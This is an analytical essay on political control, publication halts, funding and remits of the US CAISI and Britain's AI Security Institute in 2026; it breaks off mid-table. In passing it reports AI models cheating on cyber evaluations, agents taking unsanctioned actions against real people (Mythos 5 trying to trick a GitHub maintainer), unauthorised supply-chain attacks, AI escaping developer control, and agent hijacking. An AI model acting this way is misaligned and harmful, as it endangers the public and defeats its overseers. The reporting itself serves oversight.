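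On 8 November, the Associated Press reported a claim by two former government officials that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two requested anonymity to protect current staff. The ABC News version of the story doesn't identify the office or who made the request. The request may be a looser form of the October plan or something separate. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

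An informal reporting line outside NIST is arguably worse for CAISI's credibility than an open transfer. If the President moved CAISI into the White House by order, readers could give its statements less weight and Congress could ask about the change. Under an informal arrangement, its reports still carry NIST's name, but the people who write them may need approval from outside NIST.

The White House side of the reporting line has also changed. In early October President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" that includes the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton is now also due to lead the White House cyber office while Kirsten Davies seeks Senate confirmation as National Cyber Director (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief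 Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). Some of CAISI's leaders would then report to the Director of National Intelligence, if the October plan survives and the reporting line belongs to the office rather than to Cairncross personally.

### Coordination or control

The administration's stated reason is coordination. The White House official told The Information that problems working with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leadership closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

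According to the ABC News story, some people argue that being nearer the President would give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument has some merit, because an institute can be fully independent and still have no effect if nobody with power reads its work. In the export control episode, the government's best technical testers had only a marginal role in the decision they were best qualified to inform.

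The critics who spoke to the Associated Press feared that findings would be altered or muted. Muting has already happened, but no public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding. The documented interventions concern who leads the centre and what the public gets to read. Besides the publication halt, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website in May that described CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation, according to Transformer.

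That absence of evidence offers limited reassurance. CAISI stopped publishing assessments in June, so outsiders have had no new ones to check against other laboratories' results. They would probably learn of an altered finding only from a leaked draft or a staff member willing to speak.

Whether the October plan is justified depends on how close to the White House CAISI's leaders need to be for coordination. CAISI could send Kratsios every finished report the same day and leave its leaders in the Commerce Department. Moving them gives White House officials authority over the people who decide what the reports contain, which goes well beyond early access. The best argument for the move is that officials can easily ignore reports from a small unit and listen only to people who are present when decisions are made. That may well be right, but the move that gives CAISI's findings more influence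 inside the government also gives everyone outside it a reason to trust them less.

If CAISI's budget grows because a senior White House figure likes it, the centre's staff will know that their funding depends on keeping that person's favour.

### Britain's chain, before and after July 2026

For most of UK AISI's existence, its director reported to DSIT's director general for AI, a senior civil servant. Above the director general were DSIT's top civil servant, a junior minister and the Secretary of State. The director general's official profile, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists two responsibilities, "AI opportunities" and the institute, so one official oversaw both the promotion of AI and the body that tested it for dangers.

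The Secretary of State could change the institute a great deal without asking Parliament. Peter Kyle, who then held the post, announced its 2025 name change at a conference in Munich and explained the decision ten days later in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025).

Moving the institute was almost as easy. The government announced the break-up of DSIT in a written statement on 21 July 2026, and the changes were to take practical effect that day where possible (Markson, 2026, *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*). Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary and Britain's most senior civil servant, was to lead the new office, and Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, was to give it political leadership.

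UK AISI now shares that office with an AI Taskforce whose job is to promote growth and transform public services. According to the government's press release *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the taskforce reports to Romeo and to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and its chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the Prime Minister. The release names the office responsible for UK AISI but not the person the institute reports to. Ollie Ilott, a civil servant, leads the taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). He was UK AISI's founding director and, from August 2025, the DSIT director general responsible for it.

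Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* describes Narayan's post as joint between the Cabinet Office and the business department. *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop's comment for the Institute for Government think tank, calls the break-up a mistake and warns of confusion unless the Prime Minister demands clearer responsibilities. Dunlop is worried about effectiveness rather than independence, but unclear responsibilities are a problem for both. An outsider would struggle to find out which official could delay a UK AISI statement.

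### Who has run UK AISI

Ilott left for the DSIT job in August 2025. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, took over as interim director. The institute did not announce this prominently. It confirmed the appointment after a journalist asked, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026 and Henry de Zoete became director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. The government profile *Nate Burnikell* describes a career civil servant who was head of safety in the taskforce that became UK AISI and later ran its research unit, though UKTN presents Burnikell as a newcomer.

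De Zoete's background is more political. According to Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, he was a special adviser (a political appointee) in the education department from 2010 to 2013, and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI until July 2024. Conservatives led the government in both periods, and a Labour government has now given him this job, so party loyalty is unlikely to explain his appointment. A sceptic could still hold his long experience of working for ministers against the institute, though it probably also helps him get heard. The November letter from de Zoete and Burnikell went straight to the Prime Minister, whose office published it.

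Ilott moved to a more senior job, and Beaumont returned to his old agency. Nothing in this history resembles what happened to Burns. The institute has hired freely from the companies it tests, and its scientific leaders include former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff. This raises a worry about its independence from developers rather than from ministers.

In August 2025, Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser. According to the government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), she split her time between the institute and Number 10 and, as adviser, reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State. This gave the institute's technical side unusually direct access to the Prime Minister. It also meant that one of the people in charge of testing models had a second job that included helping the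 country profit from AI.

In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Narayan thanked Leung both for building the institute and for helping to establish AI Growth Zones, which are areas set aside for data centres. Some companies whose models the institute tests may also want these zones to succeed. There is no sign that this overlap affected any result, but it is a reason to raise the estimated chance of pressure slightly.

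Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She is now vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, so the overlap continues on a smaller scale. The government said in September that it would appoint a new AI adviser to the Prime Minister in due course.

### What the civil service rules protect

UK AISI has no statute of its own, but its officials are covered by the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, which applies to the whole civil service. The Act generally requires departments to recruit on merit after open competition, and it requires a code of conduct that binds officials to honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Under the code, officials must not ignore inconvenient facts when they give advice, and they can take a complaint to the Civil Service Commission, which is independent of ministers. By convention,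 ministers don't hire or fire individual officials below the most senior ranks.

These rules would help in the most blatant case, where a minister tells UK AISI's staff to say that a redacted trial supported a developer's conclusion when it didn't. The staff would have good grounds to refuse and somewhere to complain.

The Civil Service Code requires UK AISI's officials to be honest, but it does much less to prevent silence. It also tells them to serve the government of the day and forbids them to disclose official information without authority. A minister who disliked a finding could tell the institute to say nothing, or give the work to another unit, without asking anyone to lie. No law obliges UK AISI to report what it finds or gives its director a fixed term, which would make it easier to insist on reporting. Readers can therefore trust a positive statement from UK AISI more than its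 legal position alone would suggest, but can infer very little from its silence.

### Budgets and staff

Published comparisons of the two institutes' budgets seem to conflict. The Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, reported that CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer wrote in July that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding.

Congress gives CAISI $10 million. The centre also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for government technology projects. CAISI's total for this year is therefore about $10 million without the loan, or about $15 million if half of it is counted. Britain's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at an assumed rate of $1.33 to the pound.

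| What counts as CAISI's budget | CAISI | UK AISI | UK AISI as a multiple of CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from Congress only | $10m | $88m | 8.8 |
| Money from Congress plus half the loan | $15m | $88m | 5.9 |

The Associated Press figure of one-eighth implies a British budget nearer $80 million, which could reflect rounding or a different exchange rate.

Both Congress and the administration could cut CAISI's funding. Congress decides CAISI's $10 million each year, so a hostile committee could shrink it, though bills before Congress would raise it. The administration has more control over the loan, because the executive branch runs the fund that provides it. About a third of this year's money therefore depends on the same people who removed Burns and stopped publication. When the loan runs out, CAISI's budget will fall back to $10 million unless something replaces it.

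UK AISI is funded through its parent department. The Treasury sets departmental budgets for several years at a time, Parliament approves them annually, and ministers have considerable freedom to move money within them. The institute describes its funding as backed by "long-term resourcing commitments", but these are government promises, and the department that made them no longer exists. The Prime Minister could shrink the institute without new legislation.

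An institute's size affects what its attestation is worth, even if nobody threatens its funding. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. Transformer reports that it has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with drawing top technical people into government even though it pays less than industry. CAISI has lost staff, according to the Associated Press. A short-staffed institute has less time to reanalyze a developer's raw data and is more likely to rely on the developer's summary.

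OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the ABC News story. A developer with good results has an honest reason to want this, because praise from a well-equipped tester is more credible. A developer might also prefer a single federal tester that depends on its cooperation over a regulator that doesn't.

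## Who decides whether test results are published

Testers at CAISI and UK AISI can't publish the results of a model evaluation on their own authority. Several people above them can delay the results, shorten them or keep them inside government.

| Person | Position | Power over a result |
|---|---|---|
| Arvind Raman | Director of NIST and acting director of CAISI | Heads the centre, so can approve or block its reports |
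| Howard Lutnick | US Commerce Secretary | Can overrule Raman |
| Michael Kratsios | White House science adviser | No legal power over CAISI, but a reported invitation from Lutnick to co-manage it |
| Sean Cairncross | National Cyber Director for most of 2026 | The same invitation, and a reported role in the June halt |
| Joshua Rudd | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Decides which models the government's classified cyber testing covers |
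| Donald Trump | President | Can overrule all of the above |
| Henry de Zoete | Director of UK AISI | Heads the institute, so can approve or block its reports |
| Kanishka Narayan and Louise Haigh | British ministers with roles in the Cabinet Office | Can tell officials to hold a result back |
| Andy Burnham | Prime Minister | Can overrule everyone in the British chain |

The developer may also have a say if its agreement with the institute limits what the institute can publish. Neither country seems to have a public procedure through which readers could learn who approved a particular report or what an official asked its writers to cut.

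### The order that came before the halt

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury Secretary, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber abilities of AI models. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

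The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model crosses the threshold and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

CAISI doesn't appear in the order, although it was already testing models for cyber capabilities. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, which it exercises through NIST's director.

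The order doesn't require CAISI to stop publishing. The classified process covers only cyber abilities, so it gives no reason to withhold the results of other tests, such as those of biological knowledge. Agencies are to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't mention sharing them with the public.

The order also leaves unclear who decides what is appropriate. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, read it as giving that choice to the NSA's director. The more natural reading is that the director decides only which models are covered, but under either reading no one has to publish anything.

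### The June halt

On 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. The story, summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relied on unnamed sources and identified Cairncross as one of the officials responsible. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

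CAISI would continue to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies, so the halt kept results from the public but not from the government. Some officials also complained that the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so a turf dispute may have been a motive alongside security. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much each mattered.

No written version of the instruction is public, so outsiders don't know exactly which reports it covered, whether it allowed exceptions or when it was supposed to end. A pause "while the order is implemented" might have been expected to end in August, when the White House finished the framework, but no official has announced that it ended.

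White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that carrying out the President's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", a statement that neither confirms nor explains the halt.

### Letters from Congress

Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible", publish its research. Senator Budd's office (2026) released the letter four days later. Budd supported the NSA's role in protecting national security, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Budd belongs to the President's own party, and his objection to the halt had little to do with suspicion of American developers.

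Five Senate Democrats wrote to the administration on 3 August. According to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026), they asked what legal authority and standards lay behind the government's restrictions on access to advanced models. The MLex summary, *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026), describes the letter more broadly as a request to explain how the government assesses models. Neither account mentions a question about the publication halt.

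Representative Ro Khanna is the senior Democrat on the House committee that examines competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). In a letter of 13 August, he asked Lutnick to justify blocking CAISI's model assessments and removing the web page about its testing agreements, with a reply due by 1 September (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna also wrote that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, but the evidence does not establish this for Fall.

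None of these letters appears to have received a public reply. In November, the White House also did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, according to ABC News.

### What CAISI published before and after June

NIST lists three assessments of named models that came out after the halt, so the Associated Press's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too strong.

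| Published | Model | Developer's country |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with UK AISI) | United States |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 (with UK AISI) | United States |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | China |
| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China |
| **June 2026** | **Reported halt** | |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China |
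| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | China |
| After 14 August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | China |

The halt may have lapsed by mid-July, it may never have applied to Chinese models, or officials may be approving reports one at a time. The public evidence fits all three explanations and shows only that CAISI still publishes on Chinese models and has published no separate assessment of an American one.

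That pattern began before the halt. CAISI last published an assessment of an American model in December 2024, before President Trump returned to office and about 18 months before the Journal's story. All six assessments it has published since then are of Chinese models.

CAISI's focus on Chinese models may have innocent explanations. Open-weight Chinese models are easier to test because CAISI doesn't need the developer's consent, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked the centre to evaluate Chinese models. But UK AISI has the same access problem, and it published evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. As far as anyone knows, CAISI was still free to publish then, but it published only the DeepSeek V4 Pro report.

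The halt probably didn't end regular reporting on American models, because there was none, but it made it harder for CAISI to start. If CAISI publishes nothing about any American model, good or bad, readers also can't learn anything about a particular model from the lack of a report.

American models do appear in these reports as comparisons. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes scores on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%. CAISI ran the American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capability.

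These figures fit poorly with the security explanation for the halt. Officials were reportedly worried about Mythos's potential for cyberattacks, yet five weeks later CAISI published a measurement of Mythos Preview's cyber ability. Either the officials didn't regard aggregate scores as dangerous, or they made an exception for a report in which the American models came out ahead.

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes results favorable to the model, so it doesn't read like propaganda. CAISI found that none of the publicly available attacks it tried could hijack GLM-5.2 when the model worked as an agent. GLM-5.2 also scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on two of three mathematics tests.

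The report's format would suit an attestation because, for each topic, CAISI sets the developer's results beside its own measurements and comments on any difference. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI had built. No CAISI report appears to check an American developer's claims in this way.

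The report is dated 8 July, but NIST (2026) released it on 17 July. It gives Z.ai's market value "as of July 17", so someone was still editing it on the day of release. Nine days is not a suspicious delay for a government document, but no public record shows who reviewed the report in that time.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to make its weights public by 27 July. CAISI and UK AISI published their findings between those dates. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests.

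ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone gives it initial access. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

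The institutes disclosed that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They also disclosed that Kimi K3's hosting arrangements restricted which tests they could run, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone.

The choice of what to put first is more questionable. The opening summary emphasises how far Kimi K3 lags behind American models and gives its average progress through the simulated network, but the successful attack appears only in the detailed results. Lutnick then promoted the report online as evidence that the United States still leads. Both the lead and the successful attack are real, but someone who read only the summary would worry less than someone who read the whole report. Political pressure could make a summary more reassuring in this way without anyone changing a number, although there is no evidence that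 it did so here.

Joint publication gives some protection against altered findings, because neither government could change them without the other institute noticing. It protects the choice of subject less, because both governments have to be willing to publish. They have not issued a joint assessment of an American model since 2024.

### The missing censorship results

The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) included findings on censorship.

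Khanna's letter cites a South China Morning Post report that CAISI has since stopped publishing such results. CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are consistent with this. The GLM-5.2 assessment covers general abilities, cyber, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, with no section on censorship, and the Kimi K3 assessment covers only cyber.

CAISI may have run the censorship tests and withheld the results, or not run them at all. The Kimi K3 work took a week, so the institutes might reasonably have prioritized cyber tests. Lack of time is a weaker excuse for the 21-page GLM-5.2 report.

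Evidence of censorship would make China look bad, so the omission doesn't fit the idea that CAISI publishes whatever has that effect. Diplomacy is a possible motive, since the Washington Examiner's site carried a headline in August about talks on AI that the United States and China planned for September. No source offers evidence that it was the motive. Khanna's question about whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda also seems to have had no public answer.

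### A testing framework that the public can't read

On 3 August, an official told reporters that the administration had finished the voluntary framework required by the June order, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House didn't release it. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the testing metrics and the start date were also secret. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not say who had seen the document.

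Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large developers had read the framework's rules, while the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the text published, but CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still unavailable.

Protect Democracy, a US nonprofit, sued federal agencies to obtain the records. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes the nonprofit's concern that secrecy could hide manipulation and corruption. The government then produced 132 pages, but AI commentator Gary Marcus wrote that they revealed the evaluation framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

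The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents around the start of November, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Cairncross led the office when publication was halted in June, so the same small White House office has been involved in withholding both test results and information about the testing framework.

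The secrecy limits the value of any attestation under the framework. If an official announced that a new model had completed the government's review, the public wouldn't know what the review measured, what counted as a bad result or whether any model could fail. They also wouldn't know whether the government had promised developers to keep poor results private. The order calls for nondisclosure requirements to protect what developers share, which is reasonable for model files and trade secrets, but the public can't see what the final terms cover.

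The administration added a voluntary safety pact in September, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control. President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", but by early November the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor them, according to ABC News. Companies can therefore cite their membership as reassurance, even though nobody has been publicly assigned to tell the public whether they keep the pact's promises.

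### What UK AISI published in 2026

British ministers have as much legal power to block a report as their American counterparts, and probably more than a White House adviser has. There is no public sign that they used this power to block a test result in 2026. UK AISI's blog lists about 40 posts between February and late October, including several that an American or British company would not have chosen to publicise.

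One was the evaluation of GPT-5.5, whose results were summarised by Digital Today, a Korean technology news site. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of the institute's hardest set of cyber tasks, slightly more than Mythos Preview's 68.6%, and completed "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts. A developer might welcome such figures as proof that its model is powerful, but they are also evidence that the model is dangerous.

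Other findings were unflattering to developers. In February, the institute described an automated technique for getting past the safeguards of the best-defended systems. In July, it reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. On 28 September, it reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people rely on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. It published this in the month that Anthropic declined to submit a model for testing, when the institute had good reason to avoid upsetting developers.

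The most embarrassing disclosure was that AI agents acted against real people during UK AISI's own cyber tests. In its technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the institute counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts between 25 and 28 July. In the worst instance, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to trick the maintainer of an open-source project into helping with an attack. The attempts failed and the institute knew of no real harm.

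UK AISI disclosed this on 4 August, a week after the tests ended, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October it published a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved that way. Ministers had moved the institute into the Cabinet Office days before the incident, and are unlikely to have welcomed the news that a government body had let AI agents loose on the public. The disclosure is the best evidence from 2026 that UK AISI will publish something its own government would rather not explain.

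This is still limited evidence. An incident involving outsiders might have become public anyway, which would have made concealment risky. None of the 2026 posts clearly contradicts a policy that ministers were defending, such as their plans for growth through AI. We also don't know what the institute left out. No headline on the 2026 list names a model from Google, Meta or xAI, and a reader can't tell whether UK AISI didn't test their models, found nothing interesting or couldn't publish the results.

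Even so, UK AISI differs greatly from CAISI. In 2026 it published separate work on at least four American models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, and helped assess Chinese ones. Its legal position is about as weak as CAISI's, so the difference comes from how the two governments have behaved.

### What secrecy protects

The security case for withholding some results is strong. Publishing a working exploit, or the kinds of detail that developers have good reason to redact, would help attackers. Test questions also need protection, because a developer could train a model on them and make the test worthless. Publishing a classified cyber threshold might show a foreign government what the NSA considers dangerous and how well the agency can measure that danger.

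Rankings also carry some risk, because criminals can use them to choose which model to try. Details that are harmless on their own can become harmful when combined, so an intelligence agency may have good reason to withhold a fact that looks trivial to an outsider.

Most of this is a reason to remove details, not to withhold whole reports. CAISI already does this in its GLM-5.2 assessment, which keeps the biology questions private but reports how often each model answered them and in how much detail. UK AISI has also published scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so hiding similar American scores would protect very little.

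An attestation can reveal less than either institute's usual reports. Take again the invented trial in which 40 novices tried to plan the production of a virus, and the developer redacted both the success counts and the steps where its model helped. An institute could write:

> We have read the redacted passage and examined the trial's raw data. The data do not rule out substantial help to novices, so they do not support the developer's conclusion. Of the two redacted sentences, one describes laboratory steps and should stay secret, but the other could safely be published.

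This suggests to an attacker that the model might be worth trying, though it gives them no step, prompt or score. That is the best remaining argument against publishing. If the developer controls access to the model, the institute could report privately first and publish after a fixed period, to give the developer time to strengthen its safeguards.

Deciding whether to publish test results is harder for open-weight models, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. But CAISI has been most forthcoming about these models. In July it publicly reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of CAISI's requests to develop software exploits.

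## What the institutes have been told to test since 2025

Politicians can decide what an institute studies even if they never edit its reports. When Britain and the United States renamed their institutes in 2025, the politician in charge of each also announced what it would work on. This matters for attestation because an institute can't competently vouch for evidence in a field it has stopped studying.

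### Britain's move from safety to security

In the institute's founding paper, DSIT gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Early tests would probably cover abilities that could help an attacker, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control, meaning models that deceive their operators, copy themselves or resist intervention. They would also cover "societal impacts", including biased outputs, discrimination, privacy, manipulation, psychological harm and effects on democracy.

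On 24 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State, explained the new name in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). He said that the name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that the team's work didn't centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. In a firmer letter to a parliamentary committee the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute "will not focus on" those issues, which other parts of DSIT would handle.

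The word "always" is hard to accept because bias was explicitly in the 2023 plan, and an early progress report from the AI Safety Institute announced a research director to lead its work on societal impacts. By contrast, OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the renaming as broadening the mandate to cover both safety and security, but the founding paper already covered both. Kyle doesn't say in either text what would happen to the institute's research on manipulation, psychological harm and effects on democracy, so readers can't tell whether this work was dropped too, as bias was.

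Loss of control remained part of the UK institute's remit. Kyle cited a warning from the International AI Safety Report, a review led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. He also added a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and promised that the institute would work with military scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre.

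In the letter, Kyle said he had "instructed the Institute" to play a leading part in testing models from any country, open or closed. The instruction is sensible, but a minister who can give it could also tell the institute not to test a particular company's models.

The AI Security Institute's current mission, according to its government page, is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding" of the risks from advanced AI, and to develop and test ways of reducing them. The 2023 paper mentioned "publicly accountable evaluations". An institute could fulfil the current mission entirely through private briefings, but an attestation is by definition public.

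### America's new list of tasks

When the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the American institute in November 2023, the institute's tasks included developing standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content. *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, also lists algorithmic discrimination and privacy. The institute's strategy covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024).

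Howard Lutnick's June 2025 list includes fewer risks and more tasks related to competition with other countries. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would focus its national security evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, and help guard American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation. That last task gives the centre a stake in how foreign regulators view American models.

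The statement doesn't define "demonstrable". Loss of control isn't on the list, and in 2025 an official could have dismissed it as speculative. That would be harder now, after UK AISI saw agents act against real people during its own tests in July 2026.

Lutnick also said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", and in the next sentence that AI systems would remain secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory". Lutnick most likely wanted to drop rules on content and keep security tests, but a company could reasonably wonder which standards still applied.

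President Trump's AI Action Plan, a set of policy recommendations rather than a statute, followed in July 2025. According to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science, Space, and Technology Committee briefing for members of Congress, the plan gave CAISI the lead in evaluating national security risks from frontier models, including those from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also involved the centre in gathering intelligence on foreign AI projects and preparing for AI incidents, and ordered evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

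The plan partly restored what Lutnick's list had left out. It called for CAISI and two research funders to prioritise AI control (methods for keeping systems under human control) and interpretability (the study of how models work internally). But these are research topics, so CAISI could study control methods for years without testing whether a particular American model evades them.

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
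|---|---|---|
| Dropped or no longer listed | Bias and freedom of speech | Algorithmic discrimination, privacy, authenticating AI-generated content, individual rights |
| Kept | Biological, chemical and cyber risks, safeguards, loss of control | Biological, chemical and cyber risks, voluntary standards, voluntary agreements with developers |
| Added | Criminal misuse team, instruction to test models of any origin | Adversaries' AI, foreign influence, global competition, opposing foreign regulation |

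### How much of the work changed

Early American reactions stressed continuity. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said the body's main role looked "more or less the same". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" on behalf of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* focused more on the new international role and the administration's preference for light regulation.

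These judgments were about a press release and were written within days of it. The centre's later output is better evidence, and on the technical work it mostly supports FedScoop's judgment. CAISI has since published guidance on the statistics of AI evaluation and on monitoring models after release, and has agreed to help test AI systems that federal agencies buy, according to NIST.

Its research on agent hijacking also continued after the renaming. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, and an attacker hijacks it by hiding instructions in something the agent reads. Early in 2025, NIST described hijacking tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four simulated settings, including a bank and a travel service. CAISI later ran the same kind of test on Chinese models. The method has improved, but the published results now mainly concern foreign developers.

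In Britain the evidence for continuity is stronger. The institute had 23 technical researchers when it wrote its early progress report and now has more than 100. It has continued alignment research since adding "security" to its name. Its 2026 work on models that cheat in tests, and on why Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions, addresses the field's central question of whether models do what people want. Kyle's instruction to test models from everywhere took longer to show in the institute's published work. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article by a former State Department official who led American AI diplomacy, says that UK AISI's published record covered only American systems until 2026. UK AISI may have tested Chinese models privately before then, but CAISI's public record was the one that focused on them.

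Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of AI companies, criticized the British change. Khlaaf feared that work "under the banner of security" would scrutinize AI systems only superficially and give them a "clean chit" before they were ready, particularly for military use. Khlaaf wanted independent evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships".

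Kyle's statement ten days later instead described the institute's work as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with leading developers. The government had an answer on bias, since DSIT was funding work on it elsewhere, but it had none on independence from companies, and perhaps couldn't have had one without new legislation. UK AISI needs developers' consent to test closed models, so insulating it from them would have cut off its access. Khlaaf's warning about superficial scrutiny hasn't been borne out in cyber, where the institute has published a good deal that developers wouldn't have welcomed. Much less public evidence exists about its military work, which was Khlaaf's main concern.

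### What each institute could vouch for

The institutes' current work covers only some of the kinds of information that developers withhold. In the table below, "could vouch" means that an institute has relevant skills and a remit that covers the subject. The institute would still need the developer's data and its own government's permission to speak.

| Withheld information | What UK AISI examines | What CAISI examines | Who could vouch |
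|---|---|---|---|
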